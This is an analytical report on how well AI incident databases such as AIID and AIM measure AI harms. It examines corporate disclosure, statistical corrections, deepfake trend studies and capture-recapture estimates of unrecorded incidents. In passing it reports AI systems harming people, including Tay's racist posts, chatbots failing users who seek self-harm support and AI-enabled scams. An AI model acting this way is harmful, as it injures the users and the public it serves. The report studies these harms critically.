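Deployers can also fail repeatedly after a warning. The Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The first arrest might have been an isolated mistake, but by the third the department had good reason to know its safeguards were inadequate. The arrests are evidence about the police's practices, and only indirectly about those of the company that supplied the software.

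### How companies respond after exposure

Richards and colleagues argue that the news reports in AIID, whatever their technical weaknesses, are a good record of how people react to failures. Since 2023, AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official public response from a company allegedly responsible for the system. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports across 48 incidents and read all 638 reports attached to those incidents.

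About 97% of the tagged reports did not meet AIID's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Others contained a statement that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, which often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

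Only five of the 163 reports were official responses that the company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total here as 64, but its figure of 97% for the other reports matches a total of 163.) The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release, and a report by the maker of a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Google also published a statement when Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. In all of these cases the companies promised to improve, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

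These statements are direct evidence of how a company communicates after a failure, but weaker evidence of what it does internally, because engineers may have fixed the problem thoroughly without anyone publishing the details. AIID has a response only if someone submits it and an editor tags it, so the small number of official responses doesn't mean that companies usually stay silent.

The same limits apply to the paper's finding that a known responsible party does not lead to more accountability. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% (16 of 48) of the incidents with a tagged response. About 22 would match their share of the database, and chance could produce a gap of this size. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up three times their expected share of those with a tagged response, but their tags recorded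 the public's reaction, since no company was available to respond.

Richards and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that developers respond better when an incident harms an organisation than when it harms individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The incidents differ in many other ways, so these two cases only suggest a pattern worth checking.

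A developer's actions are more informative than its statements, and Allmendinger and colleagues give three examples. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after the October 2023 accident, Snap added safeguards to its chatbot My AI, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. These companies acted under pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so the cases show that they could change their practice when pushed, but not what they would have done if nobody had found out about the problems.

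### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are another way to check a company's conduct after an incident, because companies can be liable for misleading statements in them. Researchers studying AI in these filings have mostly looked at warnings about what might go wrong. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), for example, analysed over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies. Two studies from late 2026 started from actual incidents instead.

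For each of their 307 AIID incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the SEC over the following 12 months. They fixed their method in advance and sorted the results by the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
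| Only a general warning about that technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved. To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents where they had found nothing specific, and found none. The second category is less reliable because a second coder classified all three of its cases differently.

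Most of the incidents that companies disclosed were expensive or had led to legal action. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. Companies made no specific disclosure of any of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, or of the 57 errors by generative AI.

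Allmendinger and colleagues, in a preprint from November 2026, asked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' descriptions of AI risks into 24 types, and checked samples against human coders. They then compared each of 1,901 incidents with the filings in force when it began and with the company's next regular filing. The risk type appeared in neither for 950 incidents (50%) and in both for 845. The company disclosed it for the first time afterwards in only 99 cases.

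Disclosure varied greatly with the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk type, before or after the event, for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack. They had done so for 2% of incidents involving harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to news media. The share of all incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies wrote more about AI in general.

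The 50% figure depends on how closely a warning must match the incident. The undisclosed share falls to 42% if risks are grouped into seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Comparing the wording more strictly would raise the share. A match shows only that the company mentioned that kind of risk, not that it described the incident or did anything about it.

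Neither study shows that companies broke the law or hid what had happened. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that costs a large company very little may not qualify. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single AI failure may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size. The filings are therefore a better measure of financial importance than of candour about safety.

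In both studies, companies rarely reported specific incidents to investors (1.3% in one and 1.7% in the other), but the results are not independent because both studies use AIID and the same kinds of filings. They also leave out companies that do not file with the SEC, so this check cannot cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which developed two of the four chatbots in the Cybernews ranking.

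## Can counts be corrected for growing use, late reports and media attention?

Epidemiologists rarely see every case of a disease, so they correct their counts. They divide by the population at risk, scale up the latest weeks to allow for late reports, and adjust for periods when publicity makes doctors and patients look harder. Abraham and colleagues applied versions of these three corrections to AIID, and Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for comparing trends in harm with trends in use. The corrections work well where someone has measured the quantities they require, but nobody has done so for most harms in the databases. None of the corrections shows whether the inclusion probability has changed.

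### Dividing by use

An analyst can adjust for growing use by dividing the number of incidents in each period by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The result is the harm rate multiplied by the probability that an incident is included in the database, so it follows the harm rate only if that probability stays constant. The incident and exposure figures must also cover the same places and products.

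Self-driving cars come closest to meeting these conditions, because US companies must report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The researchers estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's published totals according to its share of the industry, which they took to be the average of 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone gives a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% gives about 7.5. The conclusion holds with either share, because both rates are below the 2024 rate.

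The same division is less informative with AIID's counts. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 self-driving incidents by 23.4 million test miles in California to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, although not all the incidents happened in California. The monthly rate drifted down between December 2020 and November 2024, but chance could easily explain the drift (p = 0.274). The researchers also cite a rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, and urge caution in comparing the two figures. Caution is needed because AIID leaves out most self-driving collisions.

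Chatbot use has no obvious unit comparable to miles travelled. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several measures of incidents and of use, and finds that incidents grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The paper repeats the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two measures each time. The ratio fell in all but one version, where missing data for 2023 distorted the result.

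The size of the fall depends heavily on what one divides by what:

| Measure of incidents | Measure of use | Period | Ratio at the end, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries on generative and other advanced AI | Business spending on access to AI models | 2023–2025 | 8.7 |
| Lawsuits over such systems | Business spending on access to AI models | 2023–2025 | 12.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and related reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | 87.5 |

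Business spending is a poor match for AIID's entries because most of the recorded incidents involve consumers. The last row makes a better comparison, between one company's incidents and its own use, and its ratio hardly fell. But that row covers only one year, and moderation actions also rise when a company gets better at finding violations. Taken together, the figures support the view that use has grown faster than recorded problems, but they do not give a harm rate for any product.

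### Scaling up recent months

Nowcasting estimates what the total for a recent month will become once the late reports have arrived:

1. Take events old enough for nearly all their reports to have arrived, and calculate what share had arrived after one month, two months and so on.
2. For each recent month, look up the share that should have arrived by now.
3. Divide the recorded count by that share.

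Suppose 60% of reports arrive within three months, and a database holds 30 incidents for a month that ended three months ago. The estimated final count is 30 / 0.6 = 50, so about 20 more should appear.

This assumes that delays follow the same pattern as before. If reporters have become quicker and 80% of reports now arrive within three months, the eventual total will be about 38, and the estimate of 50 is a third too high. If only 40% now do, the total will be 75. Scaling also cannot correct the count for a month with no recorded incidents, because zero divided by any share is zero. Even a perfect nowcast gives only the number of incidents that will eventually enter the database, which may be a small part of those that happened.

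Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between each event and each news report about it. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents had a report within four months. They therefore scaled up only the counts for the last four months, multiplying the most recent month's count by up to five. For self-driving incidents, which had a mean delay of 170 days, they scaled up the last six months.

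This method measures delays only up to the news reports, but an event can enter AIID long after they appear. The Croatian scam that used Luka Modrić's likeness, for example, took place in 2023 but entered AIID in early 2026. If a news site covered it in 2023, the method would register almost no delay, even though the database lacked the event for more than two years. A better correction would measure the delay up to the day an editor created the entry, though irregular backlog searches would still distort it.

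Reporting delays for recent incidents also look shorter than they are. The deepfake data end in September 2025, so they exclude any 2024 event that takes three years to be reported. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 were often reported several years later. Some recent ones may be too, in which case the 97.7% is too high and the correction too small.

### Allowing for media attention

The third correction is meant to remove the effect of publicity on the count. The analyst picks a measure of attention, such as the number of Google searches for a topic, and uses regression to estimate how the count varies with that measure, holding exposure and time constant. The analyst then compares each month's count with the count the regression predicts for that month's level of attention.

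For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used a model of this form:

**expected count = exposure × exp(a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × attention)**

The values of a and the three b's are estimated from the data. The estimate of b₃ implies that the expected count is 1.88 times as high when attention is one standard deviation higher. Fifteen incidents in a month when attention is one standard deviation above average would then be equivalent to about eight in a month of average attention.

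The multiplier of 1.88 is very uncertain. Its p-value is 0.121, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, so publicity might have slightly reduced the number of entries or roughly quadrupled it. The correction uses only the point estimate, which makes the adjusted series look more precise than it is.

A deeper problem is that harm attracts attention, so correcting for attention can hide a real increase in harm. The fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024, for example, led people to search for deepfakes. Suppose that harmful deepfakes double from 100 to 200 a month, that searches rise by one standard deviation as a result, and that AIID continues to record 5% of cases. Its monthly entries rise from 5 to 10. An analyst who divides by 1.88 to correct for the extra searches gets 5.3 and wrongly concludes that harm has barely changed.

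Adjusting counts for media attention is valid only to the extent that attention rises and falls for reasons unrelated to harm. Researchers cannot tell from Google searches alone whether attention led to more entries or harmful incidents led to more attention. They could look for changes in attention that had other causes, such as weeks when an election or a war pushed AI out of the news. If entries fell in those weeks, that would be decent evidence of how much coverage affects the counts.

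### The deepfake case

These methods are hard to test on deepfakes because there is no official record to check the results against. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from AIID, dated March 2017 to September 2025, and measured exposure by the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They counted the stars, similar to bookmarks, that users had given each program, and halved each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. They measured attention by worldwide Google searches for "deepfake".

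After applying the corrections, the researchers calculated the monthly gap between observed and expected incidents and ran a program that splits a series into periods with different average levels. The program found a lasting break in March 2022. From then on, the gap averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its overall mean for 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so they argue that the correction revealed a change in risk about a year before the raw counts did.

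There probably was a large and lasting rise in recorded deepfake incidents. They averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before the break and 6.5 a month after it. The date is much less secure, as the researchers' own checks show:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the high period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight every 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight every 24 months | September 2021 |
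| Series split into five periods instead of three | January 2023 |

The main analysis also used a 24-month half-life, so the paper gives two dates for the same setting. In the five-period version, the high level begins in January 2023, when the raw counts were also surging, so the early warning disappears. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but the estimated date can move by 16 months, which makes it weak evidence for any particular cause.

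The averages also imply that only about 14 of the 296 incidents fall in the five years before the break, so a few old cases added from a backlog search could shift the baseline.

The adjusted series does not measure the harm rate either. The model includes a smooth curve over time, so the series shows only how far incident counts depart from that curve. If the risk from deepfake tools had multiplied steadily along the curve, the series would have stayed near zero. The researchers also chose a setting that fitted the data less well than an alternative, because the better fit left too little variation for the program to detect breaks. They report that a low period followed by a high one appears under all four settings they tried.

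It is also unclear whether the high period has lasted. From February to September 2025, AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. In the five-period version, the adjusted level for those months is close to average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per tool really fell or the measure of exposure simply grew faster than the incidents.

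### Do stars and searches measure the right things?

A star shows that a programmer found a project interesting, but not whether anyone used the program or how many deepfakes they made with it. Stars for face-swapping software also miss commercial apps and voice cloning. If fraudsters moved from free programs to paid services, the number of fakes could rise sharply while the exposure measure barely changed, and the risk per tool would appear to rise. Abraham and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that their results show how reporting changes relative to the availability of tools and do not measure risk per use.

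Google searches reflect public curiosity, so a worldwide search index would not capture an editor's own efforts, such as Atherton's search of Southeastern European sources. The researchers concede that no adjustment can fully separate a real increase from contributors watching more closely during a period of hype.

These weaknesses matter when someone uses the adjusted series to judge a company. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after various policies, found a significant fall in deepfake risk after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, and concluded that early action by a platform worked. But AIID had only about one deepfake incident every three to five months at that time. Each three-month window would hold about one incident at most, so the date of a single case could produce the effect, and the result is too weak to credit TikTok with the fall.

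### Comparing the trends in harm and use

Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question and look for whatever evidence answers it, rather than trying to correct the count. They use the databases mainly to set a minimum. In each question, they specify the people or things at risk, what exposes them, the event to count, and the period. For self-harm, for example, they ask how many times a year a chatbot responds inadequately in a conversation with a US user who seeks support.

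The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, preferably from an authoritative source such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if there are none of those either, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains and reports "unclassifiable" as a proper finding, to avoid mistaking a lack of data for a lack of harm.

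Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends place the question in one of four classes:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

For self-harm conversations, estimated harm grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while exposure grew about 3-fold, so harm per use fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives a result of 0.55.) The paper classifies this trend as "Mitigating", although the estimated number of harmful conversations rose.

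Most of the uncertainty in this result comes from OpenAI's failure rates. The researchers estimate harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by those rates, so dividing the estimate by the number of conversations roughly gives back the average failure rate. That rate fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore extends OpenAI's own finding about ChatGPT to its competitors. It could be right, but this method does not test it independently.

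Mengesha and colleagues run a simulation to show how sure they are. They allow the harm estimate to be off by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, draw many random values within those margins, and classify each draw. The published weights are 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating".

On the paper's formulas, harm per use falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The researchers reduce the total weight on the four classes to the difference between those shares, roughly 69%, and assign the rest to "Unclassifiable" as a deliberate penalty for conflicting evidence. The 58.6% reflects this penalty, so it is not the probability that harm per use fell. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other, so neither the 82% nor the 58.6% is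 a reliable measure of confidence.

The trends labelled "Mitigating" cannot establish why harm per use fell, although the label suggests a cause. Mengesha and colleagues say the pattern suggests existing safeguards are working, but harm per use can also fall because new users face less risk than earlier ones, or because a fleet of self-driving cars adds easier routes. Crediting the developer requires evidence about the product itself, such as tests of the same conversations before and after an update.

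Incident databases contribute almost nothing to the self-harm result. AIID had two matching entries for 2024, and the researchers' software reports a trend only when each period has at least three. As a lower bound, a few recorded cases have no effect on an estimate in the millions. The databases would matter more for a rare, public harm, where recorded cases might be a large share of the total.

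In three other cases the researchers abstained: AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Exposure was a problem in all three. For facial recognition, the last survey covered 268 cities in 2020 and found that 20% used it. The 2024 estimate is an extrapolation ranging from 20% to 41%, and it counts places that own the technology rather than the searches police run with it. For scams, the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, which criminals do not disclose.

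The researchers thought it more likely than not that scam attempts were growing faster than losses, but they declined to classify the trend. The deepfake study used GitHub stars to fill a similar gap in its data and placed the whole field in a phase of persistent, uncontrolled harm. Although the two studies differ in scope, neither has a count of how many deepfakes people make or encounter, and without one, declining to classify the trend seems the better choice.

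### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a stable bias cancels when one compares two periods. If a database always catches 5% of incidents, its count doubles when incidents double. The argument is correct as far as it goes. Writing the ratio of two counts in full shows what it requires:

**count₂ / count₁ = (exposure₂ / exposure₁) × (harm rate₂ / harm rate₁) × (inclusion probability₂ / inclusion probability₁)**

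The last factor disappears only if an incident is equally likely to be included in both periods. The researchers state this condition as an assumption that the way of measuring stays fixed. Mandatory crash reports come close to meeting it, but a database that depends on journalists and a few contributors may not.

Stanford HAI's headline figure, AIID's annual total, rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If the probability that AIID includes a harmful event had also risen 55%, say from 2.0% to 3.1%, the whole increase could have come from better recording, without any rise in harmful events.

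A change of that size is quite possible, because AIID's way of collecting incidents changed over time. Atherton has submitted far more incidents since May 2024 than in all the years before, though this may be partly because more incidents were happening. AIM's software change in November 2024 creates a similar problem until the OECD has reprocessed all the older entries.

The overall inclusion probability can change even if the probability for each kind of event stays the same. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen each year, and the database records 50% of the public ones and 1% of the private ones. With 100 public and 900 private events, it records 59. If the next year has 200 public and 800 private events, it records 108. The count rises by 83% only because more of the events are public. Keeping the method of measurement fixed would not prevent this, but an analyst could avoid it by comparing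 each kind of event separately.

The inclusion probability may also be falling, if growing under-reporting outweighs rising attention, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests. In that case, part of the fall in the paper's ratio of incidents to use comes from under-reporting.

AIID's entries on generative and other advanced AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the paper's index of use grew 19-fold. For harm per use to have stayed the same, the probability that an incident enters the database would have had to fall by nearly 90% in those two years. A fall that large seems unlikely for deaths and lawsuits, which reporters still follow closely, but it is entirely believable for ordinary chatbot errors, which might have made the news in 2023 and would interest few editors now.

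## Can the number of unrecorded events be estimated?

Researchers could estimate how many events narrowly missed being included in the databases, but nobody can work out from the databases alone how many had no chance of being included, such as failures that only a company's own staff saw.

Epidemiologists have two main ways to estimate how many cases they have missed. Capture-recapture infers the number of missed cases from the overlap between two or more lists. A multiplier method measures under-reporting in a small sample and scales up the routine count to match. Either could provide a measured probability that an incident enters the database, which the corrections for growing use and media attention lack.

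### How two lists can reveal a hidden total

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the biologists probably marked about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists apply the method to lists of patients. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites such studies of cancer, tuberculosis and HIV.

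Suppose one database lists 100 events from a given year, another lists 80, and 20 events appear in both. The first database contains 25% of the events in the second. If events enter the two databases independently, the first should also contain about 25% of all events, including those that neither recorded. Its 100 events would then be about a quarter of the total, so the estimated total is about 400.

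The same reasoning gives a formula. Let N be the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ the lengths of the two lists, and m the number of events on both. Independence means that an event's chance of being on both lists is the product of its chances of being on each:

**m / N = (n₁ / N) × (n₂ / N)**

Solving for N gives:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400**

The two lists name 160 different events between them, so 240 are missing from both.

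This formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version reduces the first problem and avoids the second by adding one to each count:

**N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 101 × 81 / 21 − 1 ≈ 389**

The usual 95% confidence interval around this estimate runs from about 264 to 513. It accounts for chance but not for errors in the formula's assumptions.

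### Do AIID and AIM meet the assumptions?

There are four assumptions:

- **Closed population:** both lists cover the same set of events, and no event joins or leaves the set in the meantime.
- **Correct matching:** the analyst can tell which entries on the two lists describe the same event.
- **Independence:** an event on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other.
- **Equal chance of capture:** every event is as likely as any other to appear on a given list.

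An analyst can partly close the population by choosing a past year. Late entries would then have little effect on the estimate if they were random. For example, if the first database had so far added a random half of its 100 events, the overlap would also halve, and the estimate would still be 50 × 80 / 10 = 400. But AIID's late entries are not random. Atherton's search of the Southeastern European press added local scams that AIM, which relies on international outlets, was unlikely to have. Such events raise the estimate because they lengthen one list without adding much to the overlap.

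Different definitions have the same effect. Agarwal and Nene note that AIAAIC includes "incidents and controversies" while AIID requires a harm or near harm. Suppose that 30 of the second list's 80 events were controversies that did not meet the first list's definition. The estimate for events that meet both definitions would then be 100 × 50 / 20 = 250, not 400.

Matching is difficult even within one database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) treats linking new reports to existing AIID incidents as a research problem and proposes software to help AIID's maintainers find related incidents. Two separate scams that use the same actor's face may produce almost identical news stories, so similar wording does not prove a match.

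Small matching errors can change the estimate substantially. If the analyst misses 5 of the 20 shared events, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. If the analyst wrongly matches 5 extra pairs, it falls to 320. Duplicate entries, which are common in AIM, also inflate the estimate. If the second database has 120 entries for its 80 events, and the analyst matches each shared event only once, the estimate becomes 600.

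Independence is the least plausible assumption. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes AIM and AIAAIC as indexing public reports similar to AIID's, and Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on "substantially overlapping" sources. Richards and colleagues find that AIAAIC and AIID both rely mainly on news and trade media. A long article in a major newspaper makes an event more likely to enter all three databases. If the true total is 400 but shared coverage raises the overlap from 20 events to 40, the formula gives an estimate of only 200.

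The estimate is also lower when some events are easier to find than others and the same ones are easy for both databases. Suppose 100 of the 400 events are dramatic and 300 are dull, and each database independently records 80% of the dramatic events and 5% of the dull ones. Each then holds about 95 events, with about 65 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 139.

The analyst could avoid this error by estimating the two kinds of event separately. But the expected overlap for the dull events is less than one event, and nearly half the time there would be no overlap. The method is therefore least reliable for the kinds of event that the databases miss most often.

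Shared sources and events' unequal chances of being recorded make the estimated total too low, while missed matches between databases, duplicate records and events that fit only one database's definition make it too high. A believable estimate from AIID and AIM could therefore be the result of large errors that happen to cancel.

### Has anyone measured the overlap?

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of unrecorded AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on the method in epidemiology but do not apply it to their data. Several researchers have combined or compared the databases, but none reports how many incidents the databases share.

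Allmendinger and colleagues came closest. Of their 9,001 distinct incidents, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129 came from AIM, after the researchers had merged AIM's duplicates into the matching AIID or AIAAIC incidents. They do not say how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. If one treats AIID and AIAAIC as a single list, the estimated total depends heavily on that missing number:

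| Incidents on both lists, if it were | Estimated total | Missing from all three databases |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38,100 | 29,100 |
| 1,000 | 20,500 | 11,500 |
| 1,500 | 14,600 | 5,600 |
| 2,000 | 11,700 | 2,700 |

The researchers have released their data, so someone could probably count the overlap, but the way they matched records would still be a problem. They first joined records that shared an article address or an AIID identifier. Software then grouped similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model decided which ones described the same incident. AIM dates an event by when the news report appeared, so a story about a lawsuit could be dated well over 45 days after the AIID entry on the original harm and remain separate from it.

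The language model also had instructions to keep records separate when it was unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule is sensible for building a catalogue, but it biases capture-recapture estimates, since every missed match reduces the overlap and raises the estimated total.

Jiao and colleagues' study of harm to children has a similar gap. Its figures for AIM, AIAAIC and AIID add up to its total of 1,331 incidents because the researchers excluded duplicates and credited each incident to one source. Anyone who treated these figures as separate lists to estimate the number of unrecorded events would find no overlap and have to divide by zero. Agarwal and Nene compared the procedures and data fields of AIAAIC, which had 905 incidents in May 2024, and AIID, which had 657, but did not examine which incidents the two shared.

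For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual self-harm cases in AIID and three in AIM, so the two databases could share between none and three cases. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 27 if they share none and 6 if they share all three. Both totals are compatible with the estimate of 4 million bad chatbot responses that year, because capture-recapture estimates only the number of events of the kind the databases can record.

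*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI, reports how many sources covered each attack. It listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. Two or more independent publishers had reported 57 of them, only one had reported 201, and 31 were known only through an incident database.

When most events on a list have a single source, many others probably have none. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of missing events by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. Here, 201 attacks had one publisher and at most 57 had exactly two, so the minimum is 201² / (2 × 57), or about 354 attacks that nobody published.

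This figure is weak evidence because it depends on the assumption that several publishers could have reported each attack. An AI company can sometimes see in its logs that a hacker used its model when no outsider could know. Only one publisher reports such an attack, because no other organisation had the evidence.

### Events that no list could record

Suppose that 1,000 harmful events and near misses happen in a year, and 600 of them never become known outside the company concerned. Two databases independently record some of the other 400. One has a 25% chance of recording each event, and the other has a 20% chance. They will hold about 100 and 80 events, with about 20 in common, and the formula gives 400. This estimate is correct for the events that became known outside the company, but it omits the other 600.

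More complete databases would not solve the problem. If each recorded 90% of the 400 public events, they would hold 360 events each and share 324. The estimate would again be 400, now with a 95% interval of only 396 to 404. It would look precise but still leave out all 600 internal events.

The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026 were events of this kind until the company described them that August. An estimate made in July would have excluded them, however many news databases it used. Disclosure can change which events an estimate covers, so the estimated total for May might rise between July and September even if the method and the events themselves stayed the same.

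Researchers who count deaths in wars and on migration routes face the same limit. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents went unreported. It divides the incidents into groups, such as periods or regions, notes which systems reported each one, and uses a statistical model to estimate how many in each group no system reported. If a boat sinks with everyone aboard and nobody on land knows that it had left, no reporting system can record the deaths, and the overlap between systems provides no information about such boats.

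The migration study also estimates the numbers of incidents and deaths separately, because one incident can involve one death or many. Anyone who applied the method to AI incidents would need to estimate the number of people harmed separately too, because an estimate that AIID had missed 500 incidents would give little information about it.

### What a third list adds

A third list can reveal that the first two depend on each other. Suppose that two news databases draw on the same 400 public events as before, but their shared sources have raised the overlap from 20 events to 40. The analyst adds a list of court cases, which includes a quarter of the 400 whether or not the press covered them:

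| Where the event appears | Events |
|---|---|
| Both news databases and the court list | 10 |
| Both news databases only | 30 |
| First news database and the court list | 15 |
| Second news database and the court list | 10 |
| First news database only | 45 |
| Second news database only | 30 |
| Court list only | 65 |
| None of the three | Unknown |

The two news databases alone give an estimate of 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 events. This must be too low, because the three lists already contain 205 different events.

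Statisticians usually analyse such a table with a log-linear model. It writes the logarithm of the expected number in each row as a sum of terms. One term sets the general level, one for each list reflects how many events that list includes, and one for each pair of lists reflects how strongly the two tend to include the same events. With all three pair terms in the model, the missing number is the product of the counts in an odd number of lists, divided by the product of the counts in exactly two:

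**missing = (10 × 45 × 30 × 65) / (30 × 15 × 10) = 195**

Adding 195 to the 205 recorded events gives 400, so the model has removed the error caused by the shared sources.

It can do this only by assuming no further dependence among all three lists together. The table has seven known counts, just enough to estimate the model's seven terms. An eighth term, for dependence among all three lists, would require the unknown eighth count. A model that includes this term and sets the missing number at 795 fits the seven known counts exactly as well as one that sets it at 195. The data therefore do not determine which number is right, though 795 is right if 600 internal events also took place. Without some assumption about this dependence, the missing number has no upper limit, so even an analyst who only wants a range must assume how strong the dependence could be.

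The choice of model matters in practice too. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) re-examined cases of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Some lists covered certain groups much better than others. One contained 62% of the cases among personnel who had not been deployed to the Gulf but only 34% of the cases among those who had.

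The study applied six models to the cases among deployed personnel. A log-linear model estimated 45 cases in total, and the other five ranged from 40 to 53. The published disease rates imply that the lists already contained about 40 different cases, so the models' estimates of missing cases range from about zero to 13. Models would probably disagree more about AI incidents, which have much vaguer boundaries than a serious, medically diagnosed disease recorded in several patient lists.

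A third list helps most when events reach it by a different route. AIAAIC would add little to AIID and AIM because it also relies on the press. Cancer researchers have a better kind of source in insurance claims, because treatment produces a claim even if nobody notifies the cancer registry. A 2004 study by McClish and Penberthy, cited in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, used data from Medicare, the US public health insurer, to estimate how many cases a registry had missed.

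For AI, the closest equivalents are probably insurance claims, customer complaints and automatic system logs. Court records and users' posts would also help, but neither would include a test failure that only a company's staff saw. Adding more lists won't make the estimate cover such failures unless at least one list has some chance of including them.

### Scaling up from a studied sample

A multiplier method avoids this limit by looking for cases directly in a sample. Suppose health officials receive 2,000 reports of food poisoning a year. Researchers follow a random sample of the population for a year, test everyone who falls ill and find 200 cases, of which only 4 had reached the officials. One case in 50 was reported, so the multiplier is 50 and the estimated total is 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 cases a year.

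The estimate is rough because the sample contains only four reported cases. The true reporting rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which would put the total between 40,000 and 360,000. The method also assumes that the sample's reporting rate applies to the whole population and to later years.

A single multiplier can mislead when reporting differs between groups. In the Gulf War study, the preferred correction raised the yearly rate of ALS among deployed personnel from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000, a multiplier of 1.33. For other personnel, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.44, a multiplier of 1.16. Deployed personnel appeared to have 1.5 times the risk of the others before the correction and 1.7 times the risk after it. AI companies differ in how much they disclose, so each would need its own multiplier.

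Fraud is one of the few AI-related harms for which researchers have measured a reporting rate. Surveys of mass-market fraud found a rate of 4.8%, which implies about 21 victims for every complaint. At that rate, the 4,400 investment-fraud complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025 would represent about 92,000 victims.

That total is speculative. Victims could have complained to bodies other than the FBI, so the multiplier for FBI complaints alone should be higher. But people who lose their savings in an investment scam may be more likely to complain than people who lose a small sum. The surveys also ended in 2017, before most AI-assisted scams, and some victims would not have known that AI was involved.

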